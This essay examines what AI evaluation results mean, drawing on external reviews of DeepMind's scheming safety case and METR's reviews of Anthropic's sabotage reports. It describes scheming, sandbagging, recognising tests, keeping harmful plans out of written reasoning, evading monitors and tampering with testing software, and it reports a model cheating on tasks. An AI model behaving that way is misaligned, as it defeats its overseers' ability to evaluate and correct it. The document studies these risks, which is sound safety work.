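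Scores can also fit the network and still be a poor guide to behaviour. Reynolds describes a study in which researchers gave language models psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality. Some of the scores were related much as the theory predicts, with models that scored higher for sexism tending to score higher for racism. But the models ranked differently on matching practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the test and task rankings ran in opposite directions. Freiesleben does require researchers to check whether a score predicts the behaviour it stands for, so this is a problem for those tests more than for his account. Safety evaluators still have good reason to check behaviour even when test scores agree with one another.

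A network for intrusion skill could help testers interpret the 60 failures. Suppose nearly all AI models that are good at exploiting software flaws and at finishing long tasks also get through the replica. If a model did very well at both but failed all 60 attempts, testers would have reason to suspect weak elicitation, a fault in the replica, or deliberate underperformance. They could notice this anomaly even if nobody had written a safety case.

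### What an AI model can do

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that an AI model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Harding and Sharadin point out that before a test can bear on such a claim, testers have to decide which situations to use and what counts as success in each one. Their example is testing whether a man can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If we test him only on vases from the Yuan dynasty, his success is evidence about Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough.

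A test has what psychologists call ecological validity if it resembles the conditions in which people will use the AI model. The same test can therefore be valid for one deployment and not for another, which seems to support the case-dependent reading. But Harding and Sharadin add that, for anyone interested in a different deployment, the test is still evidence of a more specific ability. If the replica contained only up-to-date software, the 60 failures would be evidence about the model's ability with up-to-date networks, even if most of the assistant's users had access to older ones.

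Testers also have to decide what they are testing. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function at its core and treat everything around it as background conditions, including hidden instructions, content filters and the method of choosing each word. On this view, adding a filter before release changes the conditions but not the model, so the earlier result may no longer apply. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might write malware with help from a model that couldn't write it alone. The 60 failures concern a model working alone, so they are weak evidence about what a user could do with its help.

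A result can depend heavily on what counts as success. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

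The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so a reader who sees only one could be badly misled. Choosing between them requires deciding what counts as completing a task. Someone who wants to hire out the AI model for honest work should count cheating as failure, but someone who wants to know how much it can get done by any means might not. Either choice is an interpretation, but neither requires a claim that the model is safe to release. A safety case might later give its authors a reason to prefer one figure, but they could still understand the other two.

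### Green emeralds

A clear definition of success does not settle which unobserved cases a result applies to. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if somebody examined it before a certain date and it was green, or if nobody examined it before then and it is blue. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

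Reynolds points out that benchmark results have rival interpretations of the same kind as grue, but more plausible. An AI model that answers legal questions correctly from texts the testers supply might be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering questions about texts it is given. Both descriptions fit every answer in the test, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law. A thousand more questions of the same type wouldn't show which description is right.

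The 60 failures also fit several rival descriptions. The AI model may be unable to break into any company network, it may be unable to break into only those without old software, or it may fail whenever it recognises a test. Srivastava's proof deliberately constructs a rival description of this kind with its hidden switch.

Goodman thought we should prefer words that people have used successfully in past predictions. Reynolds doesn't rely on any single criterion, and asks only that people state the rule they use to extend a result, so that others can look for cases where the rule fails. Testers can then vary whatever the rival descriptions disagree about. In the network test, they could add old software to the replica and repeat the attempts.

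### Sound studies that don't add up

Suppose researchers have justified every step from a test to a conclusion. It is tempting to think that they have justified the whole chain. Reynolds argues that this doesn't follow, and writes

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is C₁ followed by C₂. "Warr" means that there is enough support for the intended use. The crossed arrow means "does not imply".

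His main example is legal research. Suppose one study finds that an AI model correctly answers 90% of legal questions about supplied texts. Another study, of an application that searches a legal database and drafts memos, finds that reviewing lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations. Both findings could be true while 20% of the final memos have a serious defect because the application left out a decisive court ruling. The first study didn't test the search, and the lawyers in the second were looking for invented citations, not missing rulings.

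Legal publishers advertised that their research tools were free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. Thomson Reuters' tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

Reynolds proposes catching such gaps by auditing the supposed link between two studies. The auditor compares what each study tested, which cases it covered, the conditions, the outcome, and the period. If any of these differ, someone has to provide evidence that the difference doesn't matter. In the legal example, nearly all of them differ, even though both studies are about "legal research".

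Matching on all five points may not be enough. In an example based on one of his, but with invented numbers, two systems each draft 1,000 memos in response to the same requests, and the same lawyers review the drafts.

| | System with the higher benchmark score | System with the lower benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 20 | 180 |
| Defects the lawyers catch | 4 | 176 |
| Defective final memos | 16 | 4 |
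| Defective final memos if the lawyers caught 90% from each system | 2 | 18 |

The lawyers catch 180 of the 200 defects, or 90%. The system with the higher score still produces four times as many defective memos as the other, because it mostly leaves out rulings, and omissions are hard to spot, while the other mostly invents citations, which are easy to check. Applying the 90% average to both systems would wrongly make the higher-scoring one seem much safer to use.

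The correct calculation is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where B is the benchmark score, D is whether the draft is defective, Z is whether the final memo is defective, and the sum runs over the possible values d of D. The shortcut replaces P(Z | D = d, B) with P(Z | D = d), which ignores the benchmark score. In general this is justified only if the score provides no further information about the success of the review once we know whether the draft is defective.

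A safety case could go wrong in the same way. It might multiply the rate at which an AI model attempts intrusions by the share of attempts that a monitor misses, averaged across several models. If the more capable models are better at hiding what they do, the average would understate the share the monitor misses for those models.

### From 60 failures to an acceptable risk

We can apply this kind of audit to the developer's argument about the assistant.

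| Step | What people have to assume | Where the support could come from |
|---|---|---|
| From 60 failures to a success rate below 4.9% on the replica | The attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed | Test records and statistics |
| From the success rate to a lack of capability | The testers elicited the AI model's abilities, and the replica contains what matters about real networks | Tests on other AI models, and a theory of intrusion skill |
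| From a lack of capability to behaviour after release | Certain people will use the assistant, with certain tools and safeguards, for a certain time | A description of this release, and observations of similar ones |
| From behaviour to acceptable risk | The developer has considered the other serious harms, and the total is below a limit | A safety case, or most of one |

Safety-case assumptions first enter at the third step, where people start making claims about a particular release. All five of Reynolds's points of comparison change there. The testers studied an AI model with their own tools, but the developer releases an assistant with different tools and a monitor. The cases change from one replica network to whatever networks users attack, and the conditions change from the testers' prompts to the users' own. The outcome changes from fetching a file to a serious intrusion, and the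 period changes from the days of the test to the months the assistant is available.

Capability is an awkward link in this chain. Reynolds observes that researchers don't sample capabilities, so a claim about one doesn't come with a set of cases or conditions. For example, "It can't break into company networks" leaves out which networks, and with how much help. An auditor would ask for an observable relation. Testers could have several AI models attack real networks, with the owners' consent, and check whether success on the replica predicts success on those networks. They could do this research before the developer makes any decision about a release.

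Sometimes people can test an AI application directly on the work they want it to do, without first measuring a capability. Reynolds gives an example, with invented results, of a Canadian law firm that wants to use one for two kinds of employment question. The firm tests the application on 200 of its own past requests of each kind instead of relying on the developer's benchmark, and its own lawyers review the memos. The firm will accept defects in up to 3% of final memos.

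For questions about termination clauses, 1 of 200 final memos is defective. The 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the application passes. For questions about notice periods, 18 of 200 are defective and the lower bound is 5.9%, so the application fails. The firm has learned what it needs to know without finding out whether the AI model is good at legal reasoning.

This shortcut is much less useful for severe harms. A law firm can check 400 memos for errors, but nobody can release an assistant 400 times to see how often it leads to a catastrophe. Reynolds acknowledges that direct estimates may be impractical when a harm is rare, and that learning about safety by letting a high-stakes system cause harm only shifts the consequences of not knowing. For catastrophic risks, then, developers have to rely on a chain of inferences from tests, and this is where they most need someone to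 defend each inference. A safety case is a reasonable place to do that, although the evidence for each inference can come from elsewhere.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the last step, from a score to a decision, as a separate inference with its own conditions. The decision rule must reflect the costs and benefits, treat different groups fairly, and not have harmful side effects on a wider system. A theory of how AI models behave cannot provide all of that.

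### How benchmark designers work now

Results can rest on a theory of behaviour only if someone produces one, and the best survey of current practice is discouraging. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them, and what its designers claimed.

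Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and researchers can hardly begin to test a nomological network without such comparisons. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare AI models.

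Choosing tasks for convenience can distort a result in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well an AI model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

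The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who each coded a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, not developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities. Still, a reader who sees a published score for "reasoning" shouldn't assume that anyone has tested a theory of what the score means.

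The lack of a theory of behaviour is a problem for safety cases too. A developer who cites a reasoning benchmark in a safety case needs to know what the benchmark measures, and writing the safety case doesn't answer that. Defenders of the case-dependent reading could argue that a theory that hardly exists can't give results their meaning, but they can't claim that safety cases solve the problem. For now, everyone has reason to stick to narrow conclusions, such as how AI models rank on ImageNet or the success rate on one replica.

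### Is explanation a use?

A defender of the case-dependent reading can also accept Kane's account in full and argue that it supports their view. If validity belongs to an interpretation and use, nobody can validate a result without a use in mind. People test for dangerous capabilities to decide whether systems are safe, so the use that matters is the one in the safety case.

The obvious counterexample is research that aims to explain something. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes for American teenagers, including their school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. All the teams did badly. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

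One possible explanation for the poor predictions is that life is inherently unpredictable. To conclude that, sociologists would have to rule out that there were too few data or that the survey had missed something important. The survey had recorded 12,942 features, about three times the number of families, which makes it hard to learn which features matter. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families and found causes that the survey hadn't recorded. One child, for example, had done better at school than predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the kind of data usually available are likely to be poor.

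If this counts as a use, every validation may serve some use, but that use doesn't have to be a safety case. If it doesn't count, people can validate an interpretation without any use in mind. Either way, the reply fails to defend the claim that results have meaning only through the safety case they support.

Explanation resembles a practical use in some respects. The sociologists' question determined which assumptions they had to defend, just as a claim about network intrusions determines what the testers have to show about the replica. Mistakes also have consequences. Governments may neglect policies that would help people if sociologists wrongly conclude that lives are unpredictable, or rely on algorithms that don't work if sociologists wrongly conclude the opposite. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* accepts that researchers should consider these consequences when they decide how much evidence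 to demand, but the consequences don't change what the evidence means.

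## What did outside reviewers find in published safety arguments?

Outside reviewers of safety arguments published by Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly accepted the test results as accounts of what the AI models did in the tests, but they often doubted what the developers inferred from them. If results had meaning only through the safety argument, a reviewer who rejected the argument would have little left to discuss.

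### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. It concerns scheming, the secret pursuit of unintended goals. Its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm when deployed inside the company, even if it had such goals.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an argument with two branches. In one, DeepMind claims that a system with unintended goals would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, to get past the company's oversight. It would also need basic situational awareness, or a working knowledge of what it is and how people are running it. In the other branch, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If H stands for severe harm, S for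 stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is

H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

where → means "requires", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The argument is logically valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to doubt one of the two claims.

DeepMind supported its claim about what harm requires with published research and its own analysis of threats, and its claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro with tests. Five tests measured stealth, including hiding past actions, getting past a monitor and influencing a person's decision unnoticed. DeepMind concluded that the model did worse than human participants, though the results were mixed, and AI models swayed people's decisions undetected in 35% to 56% of cases. Another 11 tests examined whether the model would find out about its own setup and use that knowledge to get round a restriction. It fell short of DeepMind's pass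 mark on these.

DeepMind's argument needs the AI model to lack only one of the two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. But a system that recognised the tests could fail both sets on purpose, so DeepMind could easily be wrong about both abilities at once. Suppose there were a 20% chance that the model had enough stealth and a 20% chance that it had enough awareness. The chance that it had both would be 4% if these were independent, but the possibility of deliberate failure makes that figure too low. The reviewers raised the same doubts about both sets of tests. They also argued that one ability might be enough, because a system with no situational awareness could receive the relevant information in its prompt.

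### Grading the evidence

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They relied on public documents, except that DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Bloomfield's method, Assurance 2.0, and he was on the team, so the review isn't a neutral test of it. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because developers tend to look for evidence that it is. This means their list of faults isn't a balanced estimate of the danger. They did praise DeepMind for stating its argument more explicitly than most developers do.

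Two of the reviewers weighed the test results by comparing how likely the results would be if each claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false, which is the comparison behind the likelihood ratio. They separately judged whether the tasks were good stand-ins for the ability (proxy validity), whether the AI model really did badly on them (performance), and whether its failures showed that it lacked the ability in deployment (transfer). Their scale had five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

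| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Performance | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Transfer to deployment | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The results were moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth, or the kind of awareness DeepMind tested, on these tasks. They were only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in deployment.

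Even the claims about performance go beyond what the transcripts support. The claim "worse than humans" depends on the human scores, which DeepMind admitted were few and noisy. Two of the five stealth tests, on covering up past actions and evading a monitor, provided most of the support. An AI model might fail the third, a long strategic task, because it plans badly, regardless of how stealthy it is. The other two provided little evidence about stealth, because persuasiveness or weak oversight could explain the results just as well.

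Nine of the 11 awareness tests were variations on one pattern, in which the AI model has to notice that it can't finish a job without changing its configuration. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. That is the right count for judging whether the model has situational awareness in general. But nine failures are still better evidence than one for the narrow claim that the model doesn't notice this kind of restriction.

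The reviewers did not publish numerical likelihoods because they thought the numbers would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. If each failed awareness test were twice as probable when the AI model lacked awareness, 11 independent tests would give a combined ratio of 2,048, but three would give only 8. The reviewers added that the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment, which arithmetic would not settle. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said that doing so forced them to examine it from several angles, but they didn't find the grades directly useful.

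The grades support the independent reading where the claims are narrow. The reviewers could assess how the AI model did on DeepMind's tasks even though they rejected the argument for safety and DeepMind had not made clear what "internal deployment" covered. The narrow claims came from the safety case, which a defender of the case-dependent reading could cite in reply. But the claims are about behaviour on tests that DeepMind had made public, so a researcher with no interest in the safety case could have asked the same questions.

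The reviewers could not judge transfer in the same way, because it depends on the deployment. DeepMind mainly tested the AI model by itself, usually in a single session, whereas a deployed system may have tools, memory and other programs that supply abilities the model lacks. To show what the model's failures in testing imply about safety, a safety case has to describe the deployed system and argue that the failures would carry over to it. DeepMind's safety case did not do enough of this.

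### The countercase against the evaluations

The reviewers also wrote three countercases against essential parts of DeepMind's argument. They argue that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that severe harm will happen. The countercase about evaluations contains six arguments, and the reviewers think any one of them would be enough if it were strong.

One criticism is about sandbagging, which DeepMind acknowledged was possible but gave no reason to rule out. The problem is particularly serious in a test of situational awareness, because an AI model with that ability could use it to recognise the test and fail on purpose. DeepMind would then be assuming that the model lacks situational awareness, which is what the test was meant to show.

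Other criticisms concern what the tests cover. DeepMind's account of situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models, using those facts, and seeking out new information, but DeepMind never argued that its tests cover all three. The tests also record only whether an AI model acted on what it knew, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but doesn't act on it. The reviewers also thought two of the five stealth tests provided weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

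The remaining two arguments are about method. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and the reviewers say that nobody knows how to do this by black-box testing alone. Even under ideal assumptions, testers would need about three billion failure-free attempts to show that rate with 95% confidence. Frontier AI researchers have suggested looser limits, but a developer would still have to show that the tests resemble real use. DeepMind also relied almost entirely on behavioural tests, whereas safety engineers usually combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment.

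Some of these arguments are more specific to DeepMind than others. A broader set of awareness tests would resolve the complaint about coverage, and a serious attempt to detect sandbagging would help address the doubt about deliberate failure. But better tests of the same kind would not resolve the two arguments about method, which apply to every safety case that rests mainly on behaviour. If those arguments are right, people can learn a lot about an AI model from tests and still be unable to justify a high-stakes deployment.

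In their six arguments, the reviewers mostly didn't dispute the test results that DeepMind recorded. They didn't claim, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed tests recorded as failures. They came closest in another countercase, where they pointed out that an AI model working inside the company might be able to tamper with the software that tests it. Such tampering would be a reason to doubt the results, but they had no evidence that it had happened.

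### Oversight and the organisation

Another countercase challenges DeepMind's argument about human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need comparable skill to cause it. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had barely described this oversight. They also doubted that an AI system resembles an employee, because it can act faster, produce more work than people can check, and run in many copies that share the same faults. The people overseeing it get tired, trust automated systems too readily, and may not understand what the system can access.

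The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without unusual stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

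The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two because Knight Capital's loss falls well below the reviewers' financial threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had adopted a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Both incidents were accidents, so they are better evidence against DeepMind's broad top claim than against the narrower claim that a scheming system would need stealth. Still, they show that a harmful change can pass ordinary checks if it looks routine.

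The reviewers described a similar danger from AI, in which an engineer lets an AI assistant change the settings of an important system and a colleague approves the change because it passes the automated checks. Later, the new settings cause a chain of failures across Google's cloud services. The assistant must be able to write code for this to happen, while stealth and situational awareness would help but aren't required. The accident could happen even if DeepMind was right about every test result.

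In the last countercase, the reviewers argue that testing a product is not enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. Developers keep updating AI models, so results for one version may not hold for the next. The organisation also needs to protect the testing software, resist commercial pressure to relax oversight, and have competent staff who are willing to report mistakes, but stealth test scores provide no evidence about any of this.

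### If the safety case was a research exercise

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide about deployment. DeepMind cited it in the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but later called its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* nevertheless applies the standards for a deployment decision, which makes some of the criticism less fair. An engineer approving a deployment would expect a log of hazards and a numerical limit on risk, but a paper that tries out a form of argument may not need either. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to DeepMind.

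The reviewers judged that the tests only weakly confirm that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth in deployment. This judgement holds whether DeepMind wrote the safety case to approve a system or to start a discussion.

The safety case also applies only for a short time. DeepMind expected it to cover immediate successors for about four months, while developers were working to improve planning and awareness of context because these make AI models more useful. The finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed certain tests in 2025 remains true after that period.

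### METR and Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which compile evidence for and against danger but don't have to conclude that a system is safe. In the reports METR reviewed, Anthropic did argue for a conclusion, so METR could assess them much as a reviewer would assess a safety case. Two of the reviewed reports cover sabotage, which means autonomous actions by an AI system that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

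METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the AI models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low and that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. But it rejected one of Anthropic's arguments for the second point, that the model's ability must be limited because users could trick it into ignoring its instructions. METR did not dispute that users could do this, but thought it was almost no evidence of whether the model could carry out a complex task.

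The most important disagreement was about hidden motives. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic argued that the model could not conceal a harmful plan without leaving signs of it in that reasoning. METR thought that training might have taught the model to leave such thoughts unwritten. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR similarly pointed out that the model might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

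In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. Two of its ratings show how it separated a result from an inference. METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals that the company did not intend. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The model might behave well in scenarios because it could recognise them as artificial, and Anthropic had not studied this possibility in depth.

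While measuring what the AI models could do, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It warned that its setups and methods of detecting cheating were not identical. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but because METR knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, it thought there might be more.

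Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier AI models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to do so. The company later told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undiscovered mistakes.

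METR had far more access than DeepMind's reviewers. For the first report, it saw unredacted drafts, an internal review and some test data, and Anthropic answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained and tested the AI model. But METR could not verify everything and had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. For the second, it saw the unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could veto publication of the second review, but it only had METR reword one minor point.

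Anthropic also revised its reports in response to the criticism. Before publishing the first review, METR cut its list of significant issues from six to three, partly because of Anthropic's revisions. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of revisions to the second report.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) went further. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main evidence was that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, a claim based largely on a survey of 16 employees.

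According to Anthropic, none of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But five had initially answered differently, and Anthropic had contacted them to discuss what they meant. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic intended it. METR thought that following up only with people whose answers implied higher risk could bias the result, although it saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

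The choice of answers was a bigger problem. The lowest option for whether the AI model could replace a researcher within three months was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. So even if all 16 had chosen that option from the start, the survey would not have shown that they considered the risk very low. METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still set its direction.

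METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR updated this review to allow for expected corrections, but it recommends the original version (METR, 2026).

METR's position is hard to reconcile with the view that a result has meaning only through the safety argument that cites it. METR rejected the developer's argument but reached the same conclusion using results from elsewhere. It still had to explain why those results supported a claim about risk. The lack of reports from users, for example, is good evidence only if somebody would probably have noticed and reported such automation. A developer also can't have this evidence when it first decides whether to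 release an AI model.

### What outsiders could not check

METR published a deeper investigation of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's AI models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Employees using the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That figure comes from interviews and informal polls, so it warrants the same caution METR recommended for the survey in May.

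METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports its conclusion that the public version understated how much development was speeding up. The estimate includes AI models that Anthropic had not released. As thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

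Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's findings harder for others to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster.

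Three weeks before METR published these findings, Anthropic loosened some of its control over what METR can publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. McCandlish said the November investigation was separate from this arrangement.

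DeepMind's outside reviewers worked mainly from public material, so readers can check their reasoning, but the reviewers could not find out how DeepMind would use and oversee the AI model. METR could ask Anthropic about such things, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that Anthropic has withheld from the public.

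## How should results be published when there is no full safety case?

When developers release an AI model, they usually publish their evaluation results in a system card. A system card usually isn't a safety case, but developers use it to claim that a risk is low or that the model hasn't reached some dangerous level of ability. They may give only a sentence or two of reasoning for these claims.

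### From test result to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers much more than catastrophic risk. For example, Anthropic tested how the model handles conversations about elections, illegal drugs and mental health, and how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards in its products, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A company thinking of building a product on Opus 5.5 could use that result regardless of what Anthropic concluded about catastrophic risk.

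For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two capability thresholds. CB-1 concerns the synthesis of known weapons and CB-2 the synthesis of novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and its summary of the reasons goes roughly like this:

1. Across the tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier AI model, Claude Mythos 5.1.
2. It did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.
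3. These weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.
4. Opus 5.5 has therefore not reached CB-2.
5. Anthropic can release it with the biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

The first two steps describe test results, although "modestly" is a judgement about them. The third is an argument about danger, and the last is a decision. This is far short of a safety case, but a critic can challenge each step separately and can see that the conclusion might not hold for an AI model without those weaknesses.

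The third step depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold, and that definition has changed. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the old definition covered an AI model that could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons. Since version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its policy for managing severe risks, the definition has covered only a model that could functionally substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. thezvi thinks this weakens the policy because the new threshold is harder to reach. An AI model could be very useful to a weapons team without being able to replace its best virologist, so the same test results might meet the old definition but not the new one.

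Results for Mythos 5.2, a newer AI model that Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), show why the wording matters. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the system card on a trial with two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept making errors of judgement, such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant.

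Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The 15 days is evidence that the model helps a lot, and the 3 out of 10 is evidence that it can't replace an expert, but only the second result matters much under the new definition. The 15 days is also much less reliable than a count of successes, because it is an estimate of what would have happened without the model. thezvi agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have changed it. Readers can follow this decision without that number, but they need it to predict what Anthropic will decide about the next model.

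Anthropic often reasons by comparison with earlier AI models, as in the first step of the list. In May, it had also concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Comparisons save work and are fine if the judgement about the earlier model was sound. But small differences can add up. If each of ten releases were 5% more capable than the one before, the last would be 63% more capable than the model the developer originally assessed.

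For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated a set of claims about the risk that the AI model acts against its developers' intentions. thezvi reports that the model's greater abilities weakened two of the main claims, but that Anthropic kept its conclusion because it considered the conclusion to have more support than it needed. thezvi thinks the argument still mostly works, but he fears that a developer who considers only what has changed could keep relying on an argument for too long, because no single change seems big enough to justify abandoning it.

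### "Just reporting evals"

In an online forum discussion of the system card for Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, a critic objected that Anthropic had tested versions of the model throughout training and used the results to guide that training. The critic argued that the released version was therefore bound to pass most of the tests, even if it behaved badly in situations they didn't cover. The critic also asked whether a deceptive model would have produced the same results. If so, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the results are no evidence against deception.

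An Anthropic researcher replied that the company was not yet claiming to have a safety case for Claude's alignment (roughly, the model having the aims its developers intended). The researcher said readers should think of the card more as "just reporting evals". Anthropic's policy at the time required such a safety case only once its models reached a certain level of skill at AI research.

Another researcher, who had helped write the alignment assessment, said it was never meant to reassure anyone. The findings had made this researcher nervous, and readers needed a clear picture to decide whether to be nervous too. A safety case for Opus 4 would have relied mainly on a different part of the card, about the model's lack of dangerous capabilities. Both replies fit the independent reading well, since they assume people can learn from the alignment results even though Anthropic wasn't using them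 to argue that the model was safe.

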